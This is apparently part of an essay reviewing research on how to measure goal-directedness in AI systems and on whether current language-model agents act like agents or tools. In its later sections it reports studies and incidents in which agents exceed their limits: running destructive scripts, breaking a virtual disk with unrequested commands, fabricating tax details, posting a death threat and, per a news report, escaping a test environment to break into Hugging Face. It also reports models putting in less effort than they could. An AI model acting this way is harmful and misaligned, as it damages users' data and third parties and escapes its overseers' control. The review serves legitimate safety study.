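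### How much a goal helps with prediction

MacDermott and colleagues use a scale instead of two categories. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in an observer's predictions when she assumes that a system pursues a certain goal, compared with assuming that it acts at random. For a single choice, it is

MEG = the maximum over β of Σ π(a) × [log₂ p(a) − log₂ (1/n)], where p(a) = e^(β × U(a)) ÷ Σ e^(β × U(b))

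- π(a) is how often the system actually chooses option a, and n is the number of options.
- U(a) is the expected utility of option a. The sum in p(a) runs over all options b.
- p(a) is how often a model that pursues the goal would choose option a.
- β is how strongly this model favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option.

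Among all the ways of choosing that achieve a certain average utility, p is the most random, hence the term "maximum entropy". It assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. When a system makes several choices, the measure adds up the improvements, and the model also has to account for what comes later.

Suppose a program chooses between deleting the backups, which scores 999, and the slower plan, which scores 820. If it always picks the higher score, a model with a very large β predicts this with certainty, and MEG is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If it picks the higher score 75% of the time, the best β gives a model that does the same, and MEG is

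0.75 × log₂ (0.75 ÷ 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂ (0.25 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits.

If the system chooses at random, its MEG is 0. Measuring working time in seconds instead of minutes doesn't change MEG as long as the whole score changes in proportion, because β adjusts to the scale.

A program that always picks the lower score also gets 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They point out that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. The measure also doesn't distinguish between better and worse goals. An executor that always deletes the backups and one whose penalty always makes it choose the slower plan both get 1 bit when each is measured against its own scores, although only the second gives any weight to the loss of the backups.

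If the tester doesn't know the goal, she can try a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent has to walk past a cliff in the wind to reach a goal square. When they raised the share of random steps from 10% to 90%, the agent's MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01, and its MEG for the best utility function they could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09. So the most random agent failed at the official task and didn't seem to be pursuing any other goal.

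They then extended the goal from one square to four and had the agent act optimally. Its MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the MEG for the best utility function they found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those. The figures for the best utility function are lower bounds, since a neural network searched for the function and may have missed a better one.

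They also proved a result about distant goals. Suppose an executor's goal is to have plenty of free disk space next month, and its actions can affect next month's disk only through the state of the disk tonight. Its MEG for tonight's disk is then at least as high as its MEG for next month's, so an observer doesn't have to wait a month to find evidence of the goal.

The result depends heavily on which variables the tester considers. Suppose there are ten folders, so a program can choose among 1,024 sets of folders to delete, and half of these sets free at least 100 GB. The script always picks one of those, so it scores 1 bit for the goal of freeing at least 100 GB. It scores the full 10 bits for the exact contents of the disk, because one can write a utility function that prefers the disk the script leaves behind to any other. If the tester allows utility functions over a system's own actions,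 every program that never acts at random gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

If the administrator never carries out the adviser's plans, the adviser's MEG for the state of the disk is 0, because a system can't be directed at something it can't affect. But if she carries out one plan in a hundred, regardless of what the plan is, the adviser has the same MEG as an executor with the same search. All the differences in expected utility are a hundred times smaller, but a β a hundred times larger makes up for that. MEG therefore reflects which plans the adviser picks, not how much power it has.

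The forecaster can also get a high score by accident. Suppose it has to say whether deleting a folder would be harmful, and the folder is equally likely to contain backups or junk. The administrator deletes the folder only if the forecaster says "harmless". An accurate forecaster will then save all the backups and clear all the junk, just as it would if its goal were a tidy and safe disk. Its MEG for that goal is 1 bit, the highest possible for a choice between two answers. To find out whether it has that goal, one would have to see what it says when an accurate warning leads to the wrong result.

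### What if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on this kind of experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe became wider. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau and colleagues' test could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does.

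Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slides the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it a 30% chance. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. Going left now gives it a 70% chance, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to notice the change will go left.

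Two further checks show what the mouse is after:

- Does the mouse still respond to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese? If not, it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.
- Does it still respond to changes in where the cheese usually is if its choice no longer affects anything? If it does, it isn't responding for the sake of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turned these checks into a procedure that changes one thing at a time and holds the rest fixed. They proved that it correctly identifies decisions and goals, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, such as that every agent responds optimally to every change.

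The executor passes the test because, if somebody installed a new disk that cut transfer times from hours to seconds, it would move files that it would otherwise have deleted. If commands no longer had any effect, it would have no reason to prefer one to another. The script fails because it keeps deleting the largest files whatever happens.

Whether the adviser passes depends on how it chooses its words. If its search ignores the administrator, it will print a different plan after the new disk arrives, but it would do so even if the printer were unplugged. It doesn't change the plan for the sake of the disk, so it fails the second check. An adviser that predicts how she will react to each printout, such as the one that called the backups "redundant archive copies", passes because it has no reason to change the printout when nobody can read it. If she started doing the opposite of whatever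 was recommended, the first adviser would still print the same plan, while the second would start recommending the opposite of what it wanted.

The forecaster fails like the simple adviser. If the administrator began deleting exactly the folders that the forecaster had called important, the forecaster's predictions about each deletion would stay the same. But it fails only if the tester looks only at the disk. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common design for learning systems in which one part, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another part, the actor, follows the critic's advice. They count the critic as a decision-maker, even though it only predicts, because they include the accuracy of its predictions as a variable. The critic would predict differently if that improved its accuracy, so accuracy is its goal. If the tester includes the same variable for the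 forecaster, the forecaster passes too.

A forecaster can even respond to the effects of its own forecasts. In the earlier example of a published forecast, users delete files when they see a high number, and 50% is the only accurate forecast. If the users stopped reacting, the accurate forecast would be 90%, and the forecaster would switch to that. So it adapts to changes in how its output affects the world, although it doesn't prefer a full disk to an empty one.

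### Does the training count?

A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody rebuilds the heater to cool the room. It still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning. After training, the policy usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training.

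By this reasoning, even the script is part of an agent if the agent includes the programmer, who would have written a different script if large files had been valuable. This seems to describe correctly where the script's purpose comes from, but it doesn't help an administrator predict what the script will do tonight, when the programmer won't be there to change it.

Leaving out the training can also be misleading. Some researchers had proposed that a program that recommends online content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. The program would then gain nothing by changing people's opinions to make them click more. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model is usually built from data on how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions shifted differently, the data would change, which would change the model and then the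 recommendations. The complete process, including training, therefore adapts to how its output influences people, even though the finished program appears to ignore that influence.

The line between a system and its training is also less clear when the system can read. A language model with fixed parameters can learn from its prompt that a command now has a different effect, and choose a different command. It then passes the test without any new training, at least for changes that someone can describe to it.

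Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the causal definition and MEG, and in the later paper, on MEG, they criticise the causal definition. Its procedure requires somebody to label certain variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms, meaning rules that govern other variables. Without those labels, it finds no agent in essentially the same mouse example. It also gives only a yes or a no. MEG needs no such labels and comes in degrees, but it measures only behaviour in situations that actually occur. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first step and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. Applying MEG to behaviour under artificial changes might combine the advantages of both, but in 2024 they left this to future work.

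The causal procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot share a goal, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent. If the executor's score matched the administrator's wishes perfectly, the procedure would count the two as one agent.

### Does the test measure the system or the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system and doesn't reveal a goal inside it. They think this follows from Dennett's approach, in which several intentional explanations can be equally valid if each predicts well, so researchers who start from his approach can't claim to have found the one true goal.

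Some of their examples are strange versions of the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering about is as good as any other strategy. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 when a system can't affect its supposed goal, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. I don't think this is a serious problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

 

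Their point about the precision of goals is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, if the executor has freed 100 GB every Friday for a month, its goal could be free space, free space on Fridays, or an administrator who doesn't complain, and all three fit the record equally well. A tester can distinguish between any two of these by creating a situation where they lead to different actions, such as a Friday when the administrator is on holiday, but there will always be other goals she hasn't thought of.

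Other agents make the calculations much harder. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. One mouse may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, or because it has a poor sense of smell. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Exact versions of these tests may therefore be impossible on a real server, where many users and programs react to each other.

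Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify each network's task from its parameters. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that it can't be recognised from the parameters. This is fairly weak evidence, because the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, and they admit that the second program may have been unsuitable. A study of mouse brains that they cite gives a better reason for doubt. It found cells that track a mouse's progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

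Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations without first deciding what their goals are. For the disk example, this means running all four programs on a copy of the server and checking what is left. This is good advice, since it would reveal the problem with the backups at once. But a simulation covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, and describing the executor's goal can help predict what it will do in others. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

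### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues make a more general claim, which is that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each of them requires a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The adviser could likewise be the program alone, or the program together with the administrator.
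- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether a causal test finds such a source depends on the variables in the model, as Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged.
- An agent has a goal. Since some goal fits any behaviour, one needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. When the executor meets a locked folder and tries another, one can say that it has adapted, or that it has followed the same fixed rule as always.

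This argument is philosophical, and a formal proof is left to later work. It is convincing within its limits, and the results for the four programs support it. The script is a device by itself, but it and its programmer together form an agent. The forecaster fails the causal test if the tester looks at the disk and passes if she looks at accuracy.

A distinction can depend on a frame and still be useful. Speed depends on a frame too, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Physics, however, has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Agency has no such rules, so two people who use different frames may be unable to translate one result into the other. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive power, which would lead back to Dennett's approach.

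The purpose of the question often settles most of the frame. Before the administrator lets a program delete files overnight, she wants to know whether it will look for a way around a write-protected folder. For that purpose, the system is the program as installed, without its programmer, and the relevant variable is what happens to the files. The script will stop or fail at the folder and the executor will look for another way, regardless of whether she calls either one an agent. If the backups are gone in the morning and the company wants to know who is responsible, it makes sense to include in the system the people who wrote the program and gave it permission.

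The adviser's effects are still hard to predict after she has chosen a frame, because she must also predict her own behavior. Whether its plans affect the disk depends on how carefully she reads them, and she may read them less carefully once a test has classified the adviser as only a tool.

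## Do present AI systems behave like agents or like tools?

Present AI systems pursue the tasks people give them, often persistently, but they also overlook effects the task didn't mention, much as a script would. The evidence comes from simple worlds of blocks and mazes, where researchers can calculate the best course of action, and from simulated desktops, where systems can damage more things.

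### How much of its ability does a model use?

A system can do badly at a goal because it isn't able to do better or because it isn't trying. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate the two, since it depends only on how well the system does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

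GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

- R is the average reward the model actually earns on a task.
- R₀ is what it would earn by acting at random.
- R* is the most that a system with the same abilities could earn.

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

The tasks take place in a text version of Blocksworld, an environment with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can pick up, stack and measure them. Each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height, and the model can measure as often as it likes. There are four main tasks:

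- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks.
- Cognitive effort: given all the heights, divide the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: work out the same division and build it, while the environment turns 20% of the actions into random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined task: do all of this without knowing the heights, so that the blocks need measuring first.

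Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each ability separately. For the first task, they asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

With four blocks, a random pair makes a 15 cm tower on average, and the best pair makes a 17 cm tower. Suppose one model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but reaches only 16.2 cm. Its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67. A second model measures so badly that it could reach only 16 cm, and it does. It scores 1, although its towers are lower.

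The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took no more and built towers that weren't the best possible.

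This kind of haste causes errors. If two blocks are 9 cm and 8.5 cm tall, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about 34% of the time. With ten measurements of each, the error rate falls to about 10%.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from plain performance in the experiments. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers as well during the larger task as when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their scores were lower.

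The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the lapse. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built higher towers when prompted to "really go for it" and lower ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed far below what its abilities allowed.

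The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each of them. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be serving those aims well. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they kept making up the environment's replies. Newer models have since replaced all eight models it tested.

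If the result carries over from blocks to servers, a model may check thoroughly whether a folder holds the only copy of something when that is all it is asked, but hardly check at all when its task is to free 100 GB. Asking the question directly would therefore not be a good test of how the model will behave during the larger task.

### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, complete mazes as text and had it move one square at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference, so the model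 wasn't relying on quirks of a particular layout.

Arghal and colleagues put the model in a maze where a locked door blocked the way and the key was elsewhere. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third maze, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

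Nobody had asked the model to pick up keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. This seems better described as a habit than as a second goal, because habits persist after their results have lost their value. The model left the key alone in 83% of the runs where the door was missing, so the habit, if it is one, is not very strong.

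The researchers tested what the model represented by training probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. One probe correctly identified the contents of each square about 75% of the time, using activity recorded just before the model started to reason in writing. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, was right 39% of the time on 11-by-11 mazes, so the information is there but not in a simple form. Even in the largest mazes, the better probe placed the model's own position and the goal less than two squares from their true locations on average, but it was much worse at finding walls.

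If the model is acting on a blurred map like this, some of its mistakes may be sensible moves given that map. Arghal and colleagues found that about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map they had decoded. They conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. This is plausible, but the 58% figure probably overstates the support for it. In an open maze, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on some other map. The real maze also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did in nearly all conditions.

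Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. After the reasoning, the longer plans and the map were harder to read. The model seems to start with a rough representation of the maze and the route, then narrow it down to the next step.

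It is less clear that the map and the plan cause the moves. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal was somewhere else, its moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. So the information is in the model, but there is only weak evidence that the model uses it in the form the probes found. The same limit applied to the world models Richens and colleagues recovered from behaviour.

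### Carrying on regardless

There is nothing to break in a maze. On a desktop there are files, accounts and other people, and Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested whether computer-use agents take any notice of them. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer through the mouse and keyboard. The researchers describe a bias they call blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing a task regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a virtual Linux computer, 30 of each type:

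- Missing context. The user asks the agent to copy the text of a file into a comment on somebody's post. The request is harmless, but the file contains a death threat.
- Ambiguity. The user asks the agent to run the script that tidies up the current folder. There are two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name without opening it. It deletes every file.
- Contradictory or impossible goals. The user wants to protect confidential files by giving everybody permission to read and change them, or asks for a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

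A language model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent in each run showed an intention to go ahead blindly and whether it carried that intention out. The researchers also tested two additions to the agent's prompt. The contextual prompt was an instruction to consider things like safety, privacy and feasibility. The reflective prompt included that instruction and also one to pause before every step and think about whether to proceed. The table gives the share of tasks, rounded to whole percentages.

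| Model | Intended | Carried out | Intended, reflective prompt | Carried out, reflective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 89% | 18% | 78% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 58% | 69% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 46% | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 54% | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 21% | 89% | 17% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73% | 43% | 63% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 36% | 46% | 20% |
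| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 39% | 21% | 14% |
| **Average** | **81%** | **41%** | **61%** | **27%** |

Llama and Qwen did little damage because they rarely finished what they started. The contextual prompt alone lowered the average rate of blind intentions to 65%, so most of the improvement came from telling the agents what to consider, and the pauses added only a little.

These rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues developed the tasks by trying them on various agents and dropping tasks that didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The judge was also a little too strict. It agreed with human annotators on about 94% of a sample of 48 runs, but among the contradictory and impossible tasks it flagged ten runs as blind, while the annotators flagged seven.

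The comparison between prompts is more informative than the rates themselves. The reflective prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate by two thirds, even though it contains no facts about any particular task. The model must already have been able to recognise most of these problems, but either didn't look for them or didn't act on them until prompted.

The agents' written reasoning contains examples of both. GPT-4.1 read the death threat, then worked out where to click and which keyboard shortcut would copy the text, with no sign that it considered what posting the threat would do. In the task about file permissions, o4-mini wrote that the requested setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then typed the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 called the giant partition unsafe and unrealistic, but wrote that it should proceed because the user had requested it.

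GPT-4.1 apparently failed to predict the wider effects, while the other two models predicted them but gave them too little weight. A better world model would help only with the first kind of failure. This interpretation assumes that the agents' written reasoning reflects what drove their actions, which isn't certain.

Having a goal and considering the wider effects of one's actions are separate, as the executor and the forecaster illustrate. The computer-use agents in this study often pursued their goals as persistently as an agent would, but took no more account of the consequences than a script would. This is the worst of the possible combinations for users whose data, such as backups, is on the server and could be lost.

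The models in Blocksworld put in too little effort, while the ones on the desktop wouldn't stop. Both behaviors could come from rushing to finish the task, since measuring a block again and opening a script before running it both take extra steps. This is only a guess, because the two studies have no model in common.

### Newer models and divided work

Later models still have the problem. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless and the danger lies in the environment or the result. For example, a web address may lead to a fake login page, or a document the user wants to forward may contain passwords. Agents built on open models did harm in over 90% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73%, and the figures for Claude 4.5 Opus work out at about 48%.

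A task counts as harmful here if the agent does damage in at least one of three runs. An agent with a 20% chance of doing harm in each run would therefore have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of having the task counted as harmful. The tasks also differ from those in BLIND-ACT, so comparing these figures with the BLIND-ACT rates can't show that Claude got worse.

When the researchers rewrote the requests to make the harmful purpose explicit, the agents did much less harm. Most refusals came within the first few steps. The agents do seem to weigh harm, but mainly the harm they can find in the request, and they pay much less attention to dangers that appear later in the task.

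Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate worsened from 73% to 92.7% when it worked in a system where one model splits a job into subtasks and another carries them out. Subtasks such as opening a document, attaching it to an email and sending it to a certain address each look harmless to the model that receives them. Even when Claude 4.5 Sonnet could see all the subtasks, it couldn't reconstruct what the user had wanted. Each model can reason correctly about its own part without either one judging the whole job.

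The leaderboard in Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* covers some slightly newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 passes 53.2% of its scenarios and GPT-5.2 Pro passes 48.3%. GPT-OSS-20B, which solved every maze with a key and a door, passes 9.8%. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate by 18.2 points but lowered the rates of some other models. These are Labelbox's own figures, and developers have released stronger models since.

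### Are these just tools following orders?

One could also read these results as showing that computer-use agents are tools, because they do what the user says even when it is foolish. Loosemore would add that a system that ignores such obvious warnings isn't intelligent either.

The contradictory tasks support this reading better than the name "blind goal-directedness" suggests. The user who wants to protect some files by opening them to everybody has asked for a method that defeats the goal. A system that pursued the goal would reject the method. o4-mini identified a better method but used the bad one anyway, so it followed the instruction at the expense of the goal. Claude Sonnet 4's remark about the partition also sounds like obedience.

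Other cases don't fit the description of a tool. When the graphical program wouldn't create the 20,000 GB partition, some agents opened a terminal and tried low-level disk commands the user hadn't mentioned, sometimes leaving the virtual computer unable to start. When a foreign student asked for a tax form that minimised the tax owed, an agent made up a citizenship and a disability. A script would have stopped at the first error, but these agents looked for ways to get a result, as the executor does when it meets a write-protected folder.

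OpenAI's agents also seem to have gone beyond following an order in a 2026 incident. The Register reported in July that OpenAI had admitted its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left the models' usual safeguards off for that cybersecurity test, so the incident isn't a good guide to how often agents will do this in normal use.

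A soldier who obeys every order is still an agent, so obedience alone doesn't make a system a tool. In most of these experiments the goal came from the user. If an agent's goals must originate within the system, the computer-use agents are tools. If a goal only has to guide the system's behavior, they are agents whenever they search for a way around an obstacle, and closer to tools when they type a command they have just called insecure. The same model can behave in both ways, sometimes within one benchmark.

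### Measuring the gap

People who use these systems mostly want to know how far the result will be from what they meant. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposes measuring this gap between a user's request and what the AI does. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of economic inequality. More precise requests won't close the gap, because nobody can list every exception. The essay illustrates this with a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and the other says yes, in the cells of the eggplant.

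Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, follows the words of a request but not its intent. Someone who asks it for coffee may get a coffee plantation. A golem genie does what the user meant but causes harm in the process, for instance by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. On the server, a Dionysus genie might change a setting so that 100 GB reserved for emergencies shows up as free. An executor that deletes the backups is a golem genie. Fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures is a plain mistake and doesn't count as either.

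They would measure the model together with its harness, the software around it, because the harness determines how much the model can do without asking. In their example, Simon Willison asked Anthropic's model Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web app. Fable found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot software and started a local web server, none of which he had requested. This is more initiative than one would expect from a system that only responds to requests. It did no harm in this case, but the same behavior on a company's server might.

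So far the test exists only as a list of requirements, without a formula or benchmark. It should take place in a walled-off copy of a real system, with real opportunities to cheat and some tasks that an agent can't complete honestly. People would judge whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The score should reflect an agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. If one agent makes ten $1 mistakes and another makes one $50,000 mistake, the second would do better on a simple count. The test also has to check that the work gets done, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

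Schneier and Raghavan also hold that if a system violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's and not the user's. A reader objected that a company which builds a bridge from steel it knows to be unreliable can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't intend the bridge to collapse. Schneier and Raghavan treat the system as an agent that can fail its user, while the reader treats it as a material that somebody chose. The measurement would be useful on either view, because a company that chooses a material also needs to know how often it fails. It might also help ordinary users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

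In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose rating AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), persistence over time, and coherence. The average would determine how much supervision a system needs. They haven't tried this on real systems yet.

The average would hide the difference in foresight that matters for the backups. Suppose an executor that never considers them scores 4 for purpose, 0 for foresight, 3 for volition, and 4 each for persistence and coherence. A more careful one scores 4 each for purpose and foresight, 1 for volition, and 3 each for persistence and coherence. Both average 3.0, so they get the same level. Chiappetta and Mahari do want designers to look at the separate scores too, and to restrict long tasks for a system that is persistent but short-sighted. They also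 suggest limiting how far ahead a system plans to reduce its foresight. Limiting the careful executor this way would lower its rating but make it more likely to delete the backups.
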